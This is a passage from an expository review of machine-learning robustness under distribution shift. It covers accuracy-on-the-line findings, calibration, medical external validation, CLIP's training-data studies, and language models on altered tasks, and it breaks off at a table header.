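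The pattern extends to methods that have little in common. Fisher vectors, a technique from before the spread of deep networks, had 35.1 per cent accuracy on the original ImageNet test set and 24.1 per cent on ImageNetV2. A probit line through just two of Recht and colleagues' results, AlexNet and PNASNet, predicts about 25.3 per cent on ImageNetV2 for a model with that original accuracy.

**Adding training data from *P* moves a model along the same line.** Miller and colleagues trained models on random samples of 1 to 80 per cent of CIFAR-10. Larger samples raised accuracy on both test sets by the amounts the line predicted. More of the same data therefore helps under these shifts. On the ImageNet line, going from 80 to 90 per cent on the original images would raise accuracy on ImageNetV2 from about 69 to about 82 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent on ImageNetV2 would require over 95 per cent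 on the original images.

Here accuracy on *Q* is predictable even though it is much lower than accuracy on *P*. The theoretical bounds suggest something quite different, because they can guarantee that accuracy on *Q* is predictable only by guaranteeing that it is close to accuracy on *P*.

### Effective robustness

The line also gives a way to tell whether a training method helps with the shift itself or just produces a more accurate network. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as the distance above the line. Writing $a_P$ and $a_Q$ for a network's two accuracies,

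$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=a_Q(f)-\beta(a_P(f)),\qquad \beta(a)=\Phi\left(u\,\Phi^{-1}(a)+v\right)$$

where *u* and *v* are the slope and intercept of the line fitted to ordinary models. For the two-point ImageNet line above, *u* is about 0.94 and *v* about −0.31. A network with 80 per cent on the original images should get about 69 per cent on ImageNetV2, so one that got 74 would have an effective robustness of 5 points.

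A network with high effective robustness can still perform poorly. One with 60 per cent accuracy on the original images and 55 per cent on the new ones would have an effective robustness of nearly 8 percentage points, but would be much less accurate on both than the ordinary network with 80 and 69 per cent. The measure also requires a line that fits the accuracies of ordinary networks well, which some datasets don't have.

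### Why the points might lie on a line

Recht and colleagues give a simple model that produces exactly this pattern.

1. Each image has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each network has a skill *s*, and gets an image right with probability Φ(*s* − τ).
2. Averaging over all the images gives an accuracy of $\Phi\left((s-\mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}\right)$.
3. On the probit scale, accuracy is therefore a linear function of *s*. This is true for both test sets, with different values of μ and σ, so each accuracy is a linear function of the other.

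The important assumption is that the same images are difficult for every network. A single number can then describe how good a network is, and a shift only changes the mix of easy and hard images. The assumption fails if some networks rely on the background and others on the animal, because a cow on sand is then harder for the networks that rely on the background.

Miller and colleagues derive the same condition using a different argument. They consider two classes of points in a space with *n* dimensions, a linear classifier, and a shift that includes a move in a random direction. When *n* is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the weight vector of any classifier chosen beforehand, so the move carries few points across the decision boundary. The probit accuracies before and after the shift then lie close to a line, with deviations that shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

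A shift that reverses a shortcut changes exactly the feature that the network relies on, so it is not random in this way. If such shifts are common, the linear trend should often fail to hold.

### Where better models do worse

The clearest exception in *Accuracy on the Line* is Camelyon17. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the training hospitals scored between 50 per cent (chance level) and 95 per cent at the new hospital. Training each model ten times and averaging the results did not remove the variation.

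In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten further seeds for one to ten epochs. Among classifiers built on the same network, those with higher accuracy on the training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. These differences in accuracy came mainly from the number of epochs for which the last layer was retrained.

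Adding classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another made the pattern much easier to see. As accuracy on *P* rose, accuracy on *Q* first rose and then fell. Four of five other datasets showed inverse correlations, to varying extents.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse pattern. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The accuracies on *P* also differ very little in these experiments, so a small reversal at the top of the range would be nearly invisible on a plot like Miller and colleagues', which runs from near-guessing to over 90 per cent. The reversal could still matter to a developer choosing between finished versions of one network, who would normally keep the version with the best accuracy on *P*.

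Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified memorising wrong labels as one cause. They took Shi and colleagues' version of the satellite dataset, in which the region helps predict the label, added label noise with a probability of 0.5, and trained more than 400 networks. Among networks that memorised the noisy labels, higher accuracy on *P* went with lower accuracy on *Q*. The correlation was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks had memorised everything.

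One explanation for why fitting wrong labels makes a network less accurate under distribution shift is that the network can fit them only by using features unrelated to the class. Suppose it uses *k* such features, each with weight at least τ, and the shift moves each in the wrong direction by γ on average. The network's score then falls by at least *k*τγ, while the random variation in the score grows only with the square root of *k*. As *k* increases, the network becomes almost certain to get the shifted example wrong.

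If a fixed share of labels is wrong, a bigger dataset contains more wrong labels for a model to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulation of a linear classifier, adding data always raised accuracy on *P*, but lowered accuracy on *Q* when the labels were noisy. The satellite experiment shows that this reversal can happen with real images, but its noise level of 0.5 is extreme, so it doesn't show that the reversal usually happens.

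### Subsets hidden in the average

A positive correlation over a whole test set can also hide a negative one over much of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on *P*. To check that the result was not a coincidence, they measured the correlation again on models not used in the search.

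These are the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

| Test data | Full test set | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a different source | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, one of two new hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Photographs from a different collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
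| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full test set and −0.60 over the 55,000. Accuracy on the full set is a weighted average of accuracy on the 55,000 and on the other 16,433, so accuracy must rise more than three times as steeply on the 16,433 as it falls on the 55,000. Models that did better on *P* were slightly less accurate on most X-rays and much more accurate on the rest.

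Salaudeen and colleagues ran controls that answer much of the objection that a search through enough examples will always find something. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. The finding also held, though its strength differed, when the models used for the search and for the check came from different architecture families.

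It is less clear what the subsets have in common. A label for miscellaneous conditions of the lining of the lung applied to 68 per cent of the selected X-rays, only slightly more than the 61 per cent in the full set. When Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe the selected photographs, the descriptions were inconsistent. There is strong evidence that better models fail on a consistent set of cases, but weaker evidence that an identifiable shortcut causes those failures.

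### Whether the benchmarks test shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test set can reveal that a network uses a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. In an earlier workshop paper, Salaudeen et al. specify that the shortcut's correlation with the label must either reverse or become weak enough compared with the noise. They also show that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy do not have a strong positive correlation on test sets with such a reversal.

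Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network trained to detect collapsed lungs. Many of the training X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will score well on a new hospital's test set if those patients also have tubes, but it will fail on the undiagnosed patients it is meant for.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* examines two widely used collections of shifted datasets, WILDS and DomainBed. It finds that most of their datasets show "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted one. The paper argues that good results on these datasets therefore do not show that a network avoids shortcuts. It recommends building test sets around events that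 disrupt old correlations, such as a pandemic.

Other evidence supports a positive relationship between accuracy on *P* and accuracy on *Q*. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned many networks on many datasets and, according to Teney and colleagues, never observed a trade-off between the two, although some datasets showed no clear trend. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the relationship as so well established that it removes it statistically before comparing one shifted test set with another. If a correlation in the training data still holds wherever people use a system, relying on it does not reduce average accuracy.

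I.i.d. accuracy and shortcut tests measure different things, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as the same. If a company wants to know which of two networks will make fewer mistakes next year, under shifts like past ones, it can reasonably choose the one with the higher accuracy on *P*. But a hospital that wants to know whether a network will miss undiagnosed patients can't rely on the linear trend between accuracy on *P* and accuracy under shift, because average accuracy is little evidence of how the network performs on those patients.

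### Confidence that does not fall with accuracy

A loss of accuracy would be less dangerous if the network also became less confident, since people could then check the doubtful cases. A network is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Suppose a network's accuracy and average confidence are both 83 per cent on ImageNet. If its accuracy fell to 72 per cent on ImageNetV2 but its confidence stayed the same, it would be overconfident by 11 percentage points.

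Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that calibration generally got worse along with accuracy on increasingly corrupted images and other shifted data. Ensembles performed best under shift. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy, divides all of a network's scores by one constant, which developers choose using held-out data from *P*. It worked well on *P* but much less well under strong shifts. This is unsurprising, because data from *P* contain no information about how much confidence the network should lose on *Q*.

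Calibration seems to deteriorate less under shift in newer networks than in older ones. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found this in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* for the image classifiers of that time, especially those that did not use convolution. The finding is limited to image benchmarks, and developers would still need labelled cases from *Q* to check a particular system.

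### Medical systems at outside hospitals

Medicine has some of the best evidence on real shifts because researchers sometimes test a finished system on patients from another hospital, which is called external validation. Only a minority of medical AI systems undergo it, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. The guide cites a systematic review in which most deep-learning models did worse on outside data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported that performance fell by more than 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale.

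Overall accuracy can conceal which kind of error increased. *NeuroPlast* describes a network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays of children in Guangzhou. On images from Qatar and Bangladesh, its accuracy fell from 97.9 to 79.5 per cent. It still detected 99.4 per cent of pneumonia cases, but it wrongly flagged about 41 per cent of healthy people. Its AUC, the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, was still 0.949. The network therefore still ranked patients well, and a new cut-off chosen with some local X-rays might recover much of the lost accuracy.

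A new cut-off may not be enough to fix the paper's skin cancer network, which was trained in Vienna. In Barcelona it detected only 18.6 per cent of melanomas, down from an already poor 45.2 per cent.

Losses under distribution shift are common but not universal. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a systematic review, lists a brain scan classifier whose accuracy rose from 96.4 to 98.2 per cent at an outside hospital. The AUC of a voice recording classifier, however, fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on speakers from groups left out of training.

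*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, another systematic review, found lower performance on outside data in all six studies it covers. The worst result came from Harper and colleagues, who tested a network on older patients with injuries. The network detected about as many cases as before, but its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, fell from 94 to 70 per cent, so false alarms among healthy people rose fivefold.

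Two of the other systems in the review lost much less. The AUC of a prostate scan classifier fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and another system's accuracy fell from 92.3 to 91.1 per cent. The review suggests that training on good data from several hospitals helped limit the losses. Six studies are too few to separate the effect of the training data from differences in the tasks and patients, but smaller losses are what one would expect if networks trained on data from several hospitals rely less on patterns specific to one hospital.

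## Whether broader training data removes the problem

In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, an image classifier that lost much less accuracy under distribution shift than networks trained on ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet networks lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that CLIP models closed up to 75 per cent of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift, measured over seven shifted test sets.

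CLIP learned from 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. One network converts each image into a list of numbers and another does the same for its caption. Training makes each image more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled cosine similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, the loss for image *i* is

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

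This is the cross-entropy loss with the captions in the batch as the possible labels. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples for the task.

CLIP's smaller losses have two possible explanations. Its broad training data may have led it to learn features that also work on unfamiliar images. Alternatively, the web may contain so many images like those in the tests that the tests are no longer out-of-distribution for CLIP. If familiarity is the whole explanation, CLIP should do no better than older networks on images that are rare on the web.

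### Which part of CLIP's training made the difference

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of text in training, the wording of the captions in testing, and the contrastive loss shown above.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" isolated the effect of text by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. It trained CLIP on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both had roughly the same accuracy on shifted test sets, so the text gave CLIP no extra effective robustness.

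They also used nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. CLIP trained on these was already known to be more robust than networks trained on ImageNet. They pretrained a network on the photographs without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted test sets. CLIP, trained with the full captions, reached 37.9 and 19.9 per cent.

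Neither the wording of the test captions nor the use of contrastive losses on ImageNet alone explained the robustness. Miller, Taori and colleagues had already found that networks trained on random subsets of a training set fall on the same line, so size by itself does not explain it either. Fang and colleagues concluded that the remaining candidate, the distribution of the training images, was almost entirely responsible.

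"Almost entirely" may be too strong, because two studies found that the training method also affects robustness. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, found that CLIP was consistently more robust than ordinary classifiers in experiments with controlled mixtures of images. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, generated images with gradually increasing changes, such as heavier snow or a more cartoon-like style, and measured how much each network's error rose relative to AlexNet's. Pretraining a transformer on a larger labelled version of ImageNet reduced this measure from 0.926 to 0.722. Two of three methods that learn from images without labels reduced it further, to 0.636 and 0.669, even though they used only the ordinary ImageNet photographs for pretraining.

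Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 24 models that combine vision and language, as CLIP does, with the same image networks trained in the usual way. On five test sets of drawings, silhouettes and other altered images, the vision-language models were on average as accurate as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while the other networks kept only 56 per cent of their ImageNet accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the vision-language models, because they started from a lower accuracy (74 per cent compared with 81) and at least one of the five test sets has fewer classes than ImageNet. Still, they also did better than other models with similarly large training sets, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

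### Removing the most similar images

If the training distribution is the main cause, we need to know what it contains. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot check which test images CLIP had effectively seen. Researchers instead train their own versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web.

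In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem From High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for near duplicates of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes. LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of 0.04 per cent. CLIP was more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images. It correctly classified 35 per cent of the sketches that had no similar training image, and up to 69 per cent of those with a duplicate.

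They then removed this advantage:

1. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using the features of an existing CLIP model.
2. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that.
3. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

The test images were then no closer to the new model's training data than to ImageNet's. For the sketches, this required deleting 8.3 million of about 201 million training images, and accuracy fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. An ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14 per cent of the sketches right, so about 85 per cent of CLIP's advantage remained.

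This is strong evidence that CLIP does not depend on near copies of the test images, but it does not show that CLIP can recognise sketches without training on any, because deleting the sketches most like those in the test leaves many others in the training data.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed a whole style of image from the training data. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and used 13,000 of these to train classifiers to sort many more. They set the classifiers to be right about 98 per cent of the time and obtained 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and tested it on photographs and renditions, after removing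 images of the wrong kind from each test set.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP was about 40% as accurate on most rendition test sets as a model trained on a random sample. This ratio was much the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

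The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because the earlier experiment left most of the renditions in place. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had deleted the images closest to six test sets. When they later applied their new classifiers to the remaining data, they found that at least 6.4 per cent of the images were renditions, compared with at least 7.9 per cent before the deletion. Deleting a sketch of a dog that closely resembles a test image leaves sketches of other dogs, and of cats and horses, from which a network can learn how lines represent an animal. CLIP therefore doesn't need near copies of the test images, but it benefits greatly from other images in the same style.

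The weight ratio from the earlier section shows why a small share can be enough. If a test set contains only renditions, and 8 per cent of the training data consists of renditions of the same kind, the ratio is 0.08. The weight-ratio bound then requires somewhat more than 12 times as many examples as it would for matching distributions. That increase is modest for a dataset of 400 million images. ImageNet's training set also contains renditions, but they make up at least 0.4 per cent of it, which is only about 5,000 images for 1,000 classes.

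Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data creates only an "illusion" of OOD generalisation. That seems too sweeping given their own results. An accuracy of 17.8 per cent is far above guessing, which would give less than 1 per cent, and models that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of difficult photographs, the model trained only on photographs was also as robust as one trained on all of LAION. The experiment does not explain that robustness, because it removed drawings and paintings but not photographs with unusual backgrounds or viewpoints, which may have been common in the training data.

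### Learning one style from others

Kempf and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to recognise a new style by training on several others. They started from ImageNet photographs with captions and added images in up to five styles, keeping the size of the training set roughly the same. These are the results when they tested CLIP on sketches:

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
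| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes on the list of possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes not on that list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on paintings, clip art, infographics and quick doodles gave about 43 per cent of the improvement that training on sketches of the right classes would have given. This is direct evidence that variety helps with a style the network has never seen, though less than examples of that style would.

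Adding sketches could also do harm. Suppose the possible answers include cats and dogs, and the training set contains sketches of cats but none of dogs. A network may learn the shortcut that every sketch is a cat, and then misclassify sketches of dogs. This may be why the third row is slightly lower than the second. Sketches of things that were not possible answers gave the network experience with the style without teaching it that shortcut.

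Training on more styles did not help with every style. CLIP failed on quick doodles even after training on all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that its internal features for doodles had little in common with its features for the other styles, so learning about cats from paintings did little to help it recognise a cat drawn in a few strokes.

### How often a concept appears

The objects in an image can be rare too. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compiled 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test tasks. They counted how often each concept appeared in five pretraining datasets of 3 million to 400 million images each. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagging program found it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators.

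For the CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of its frequency *f*:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f$$

Accuracy therefore rises by *b* percentage points with each tenfold increase in frequency. Suppose *b* is 10 and a model recognises 40 per cent of the photographs of a concept that appeared 1,000 times in training. On this trend, 50 per cent accuracy would take 10,000 appearances, 60 per cent would take 100,000, and 70 per cent would take a million. The image generators showed a similar trend in ratings of how attractive their pictures were.

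The trend is across different concepts, so it doesn't prove that adding images of one concept would raise accuracy on that concept by the same amount. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, just as telling a worm snake from other snakes is harder than telling a snake from a car. Two controls strengthen the case that frequency matters. The trend remained after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test data, and it also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images with a different mix of concepts.

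A larger sample of the web does little to change which concepts are rare. More than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies, and mostly the same ones were rare in every dataset. Concept frequencies correlated at 0.63 to 0.97 between the four datasets used for CLIP, although their developers had collected and filtered them differently.

Udandarao and colleagues built a test set of 130,000 images from 290 of the rarest concepts. All 40 CLIP models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. However, among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

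Later work suggests that the number of images alone does not explain accuracy. Kempf and colleagues show that extra images of a style can lower accuracy on some classes, depending on which objects the images contain. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) argue that how well a model has learned from its pretraining images matters more than whether it has seen similar ones. They fine-tuned CLIP on several kinds of images and tested it on another kind. A test image's similarity to the nearest pretraining image in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. How close its CLIP embedding was to that of its correct label before fine-tuning predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy ranged from almost zero on some images poorly matched to their labels to nearly perfect on well-matched ones.

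That second measure is close to the one CLIP uses to choose a label, so the result partly shows that the fine-tuned models succeeded on images the original model already labelled correctly. But it also shows that fine-tuning did little for images that pretraining had not prepared the model to recognise.

### Artificial distortions that are rare on the web

Another way to separate the two explanations is to test networks on images that even the web is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C is no longer suitable for this, because blur, noise and compression are common in web images. They therefore created six highly artificial distortions, each at five levels of severity, and applied them to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat or chair. This gave about 131,000 images, and the task was to identify the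 category of each one.

To check that the images were unusual, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network converts the images in each dataset into features, and the distance compares the means μ and covariances Σ of those features:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C is therefore less like the web data as a whole than ImageNet-C is, but the web may still contain some similar images. Photo mosaics and "glitch" art exist online, so some models may have seen milder versions of two of the distortions.

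Li and colleagues tested 58 image networks, two general-purpose models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 19 people. In a darkened laboratory, each person looked at every image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table gives the accuracy for each distortion, averaged over the five levels. The "best model" is the most accurate of those whose scores the paper lists individually, and the last column is for one large network after fine-tuning on the same distortions.

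| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best person | Average person | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent line segments | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 93.6% |
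| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with small patches of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% | 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 97.8% |

The listed models' overall scores ranged from 19.2 to 67.5 per cent, where guessing would give about 6. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2 and GPT-4o 54.1. EVA-G, a large transformer with much broader pretraining, scored highest. People averaged 47.0 per cent, or 55.2 if only the best person for each distortion is counted.

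Comparing the best models with the best people somewhat favours the models. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six people, while the best model comes from a much larger group. This difference in group size does not explain EVA-G's lead over the average person, since EVA-G is a single model. Its lead came almost entirely from geometric shapes, stickers and the checkerboard. On the other three distortions it averaged 57.7 per cent, compared with 55.1 for people.

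The models may also have used evidence that people ignored. At the highest severity, the stickers covered about 92 per cent of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models recognised it from the little background still visible. This would be the same kind of shortcut that makes networks mistake cows on sand for camels, although here it gave the right answer. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different images. Most models scored below about 0.45 for agreement with people, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

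Li and colleagues take the results as evidence that the best models have become better at handling unexpected images. I.i.d. accuracy alone would not have shown this, since a ResNet-50 already classifies 81 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and EVA-G classifies 90 per cent. The result is hard to explain if broad training helps only with familiar images.

Web data may not have caused the improvement, because the best models were also larger and used different training methods. The EVA models, for example, learned partly by predicting hidden parts of images, which may have prepared them for stickers and shapes. A medium-sized transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet scored 47.1 per cent, and a similar one pretrained on LAION scored 36.4 per cent, though the two divided images into patches of different sizes. Hesse and colleagues also found that vision-language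 models kept no more of their accuracy on ImageNet-C than conventionally trained networks did, even though its corruptions are common on the web.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on two billion LAION images, using about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions. Its average accuracy on distorted images rose from 57 to 88 per cent, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs stayed above 99 per cent. Most of the distorted images therefore contained enough information to identify the object, but the network had not learned from the web data how to use it.

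General-purpose models that process both images and text still lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 86.7 on in-distribution examples, but 74.9 and 58.9 on two out-of-distribution sets. GPT-4o's training data are not public, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar images and how much from images that are harder for other reasons.

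## Language models on problems unlike their training data

Large language models are trained on textbooks, forum posts, computer code and much of the public web, so it is hard to name a kind of question that is certainly absent from their training data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues point out in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) that this makes a truly out-of-distribution dataset difficult to define. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training text, and even if they could, they would still have to decide what counts as the same question.

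There are about 8 × 10^23 pairs of twelve-digit numbers, and the largest training sets contain tens of trillions of tokens, so the sum of any particular pair is almost certainly new to a language model. But the type of problem is familiar, because countless textbooks explain how to add digits and carry. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) separates unfamiliar knowledge, style and language. A question can be ordinary in one of these respects and unusual in another, such as a basic physics question in a mixture of Hindi and English.

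### Test questions in the training data

A test that looks new may also contain questions from the training data, because developers collect web text in bulk and people post test questions online along with the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of new problems of a certain kind, but a fifth of the test questions were in its training data and it gets 95 per cent of those right. It will score 67 per cent on the test. Deleting exact copies from the training text helps, but paraphrases, translations and worked solutions can remain.

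Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of leaked test questions in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote more than a thousand new word problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, much as Recht and colleagues had rebuilt the ImageNet test set. Some models were up to 8 per cent less accurate on the new problems. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the original questions, which suggests that these models had partly memorised those questions. The leading models lost very little accuracy, so leakage had inflated some scores but did not explain the best models' ability to do school mathematics.

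Language models also retrieve existing solutions to research problems, which is useful. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini solved one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős by finding an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose author had settled the problem without knowing it. To rule out retrieval, eleven mathematicians set up a test called First Proof from pieces of their own finished but unpublished proofs. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch right. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* goes further by using problems that nobody has solved, so there are no solutions to leak, and a program checks each proposed answer.

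### Common answers and altered tasks

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that language models depend heavily on familiar text. One of its tasks was to decode a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

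This is expected of a predictor that combines uncertain evidence with how common different sentences are. Suppose the correct word is an unusual one, and the letters favour it by 9 to 1, but the usual word is 100 times more common in that position. The predictor then gives the correct word a probability of only about 8 per cent. This is a sensible policy under *P*, because most messages are ordinary sentences.

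In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It got 92 per cent of the likely messages right and 47 per cent of the unlikely ones. Both figures were far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no smaller. The improvement was especially large on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first.

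*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on altered versions of familiar tasks. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, because each column carries at nine. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 and much less reliably in base 9. Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the altered rules, so misunderstood instructions don't fully explain the errors.

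*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made smaller changes to GSM8K. It turned 100 questions into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. A second version added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. In one question, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

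| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 94.9% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in a problem made little difference to the best models' accuracy, even in 2024. Weaker models lost more, though some of the variation between sets of 100 questions was due to chance. A model with 90 per cent accuracy will vary by about three percentage points from one set to another. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy substantially, probably because it exposed a shortcut. Nearly every number in a school word problem is needed for the answer, so a model can learn to use them all.

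By 2026 the leading models had almost caught up with people on questions written to exploit such habits. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 questions, many of them trick questions, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7 per cent and Claude Fable scored 81.9 per cent. The benchmark's developers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

Spelling mistakes still cause trouble for some smaller models. Suresh and colleagues added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with one wrong character in each affected word:

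| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
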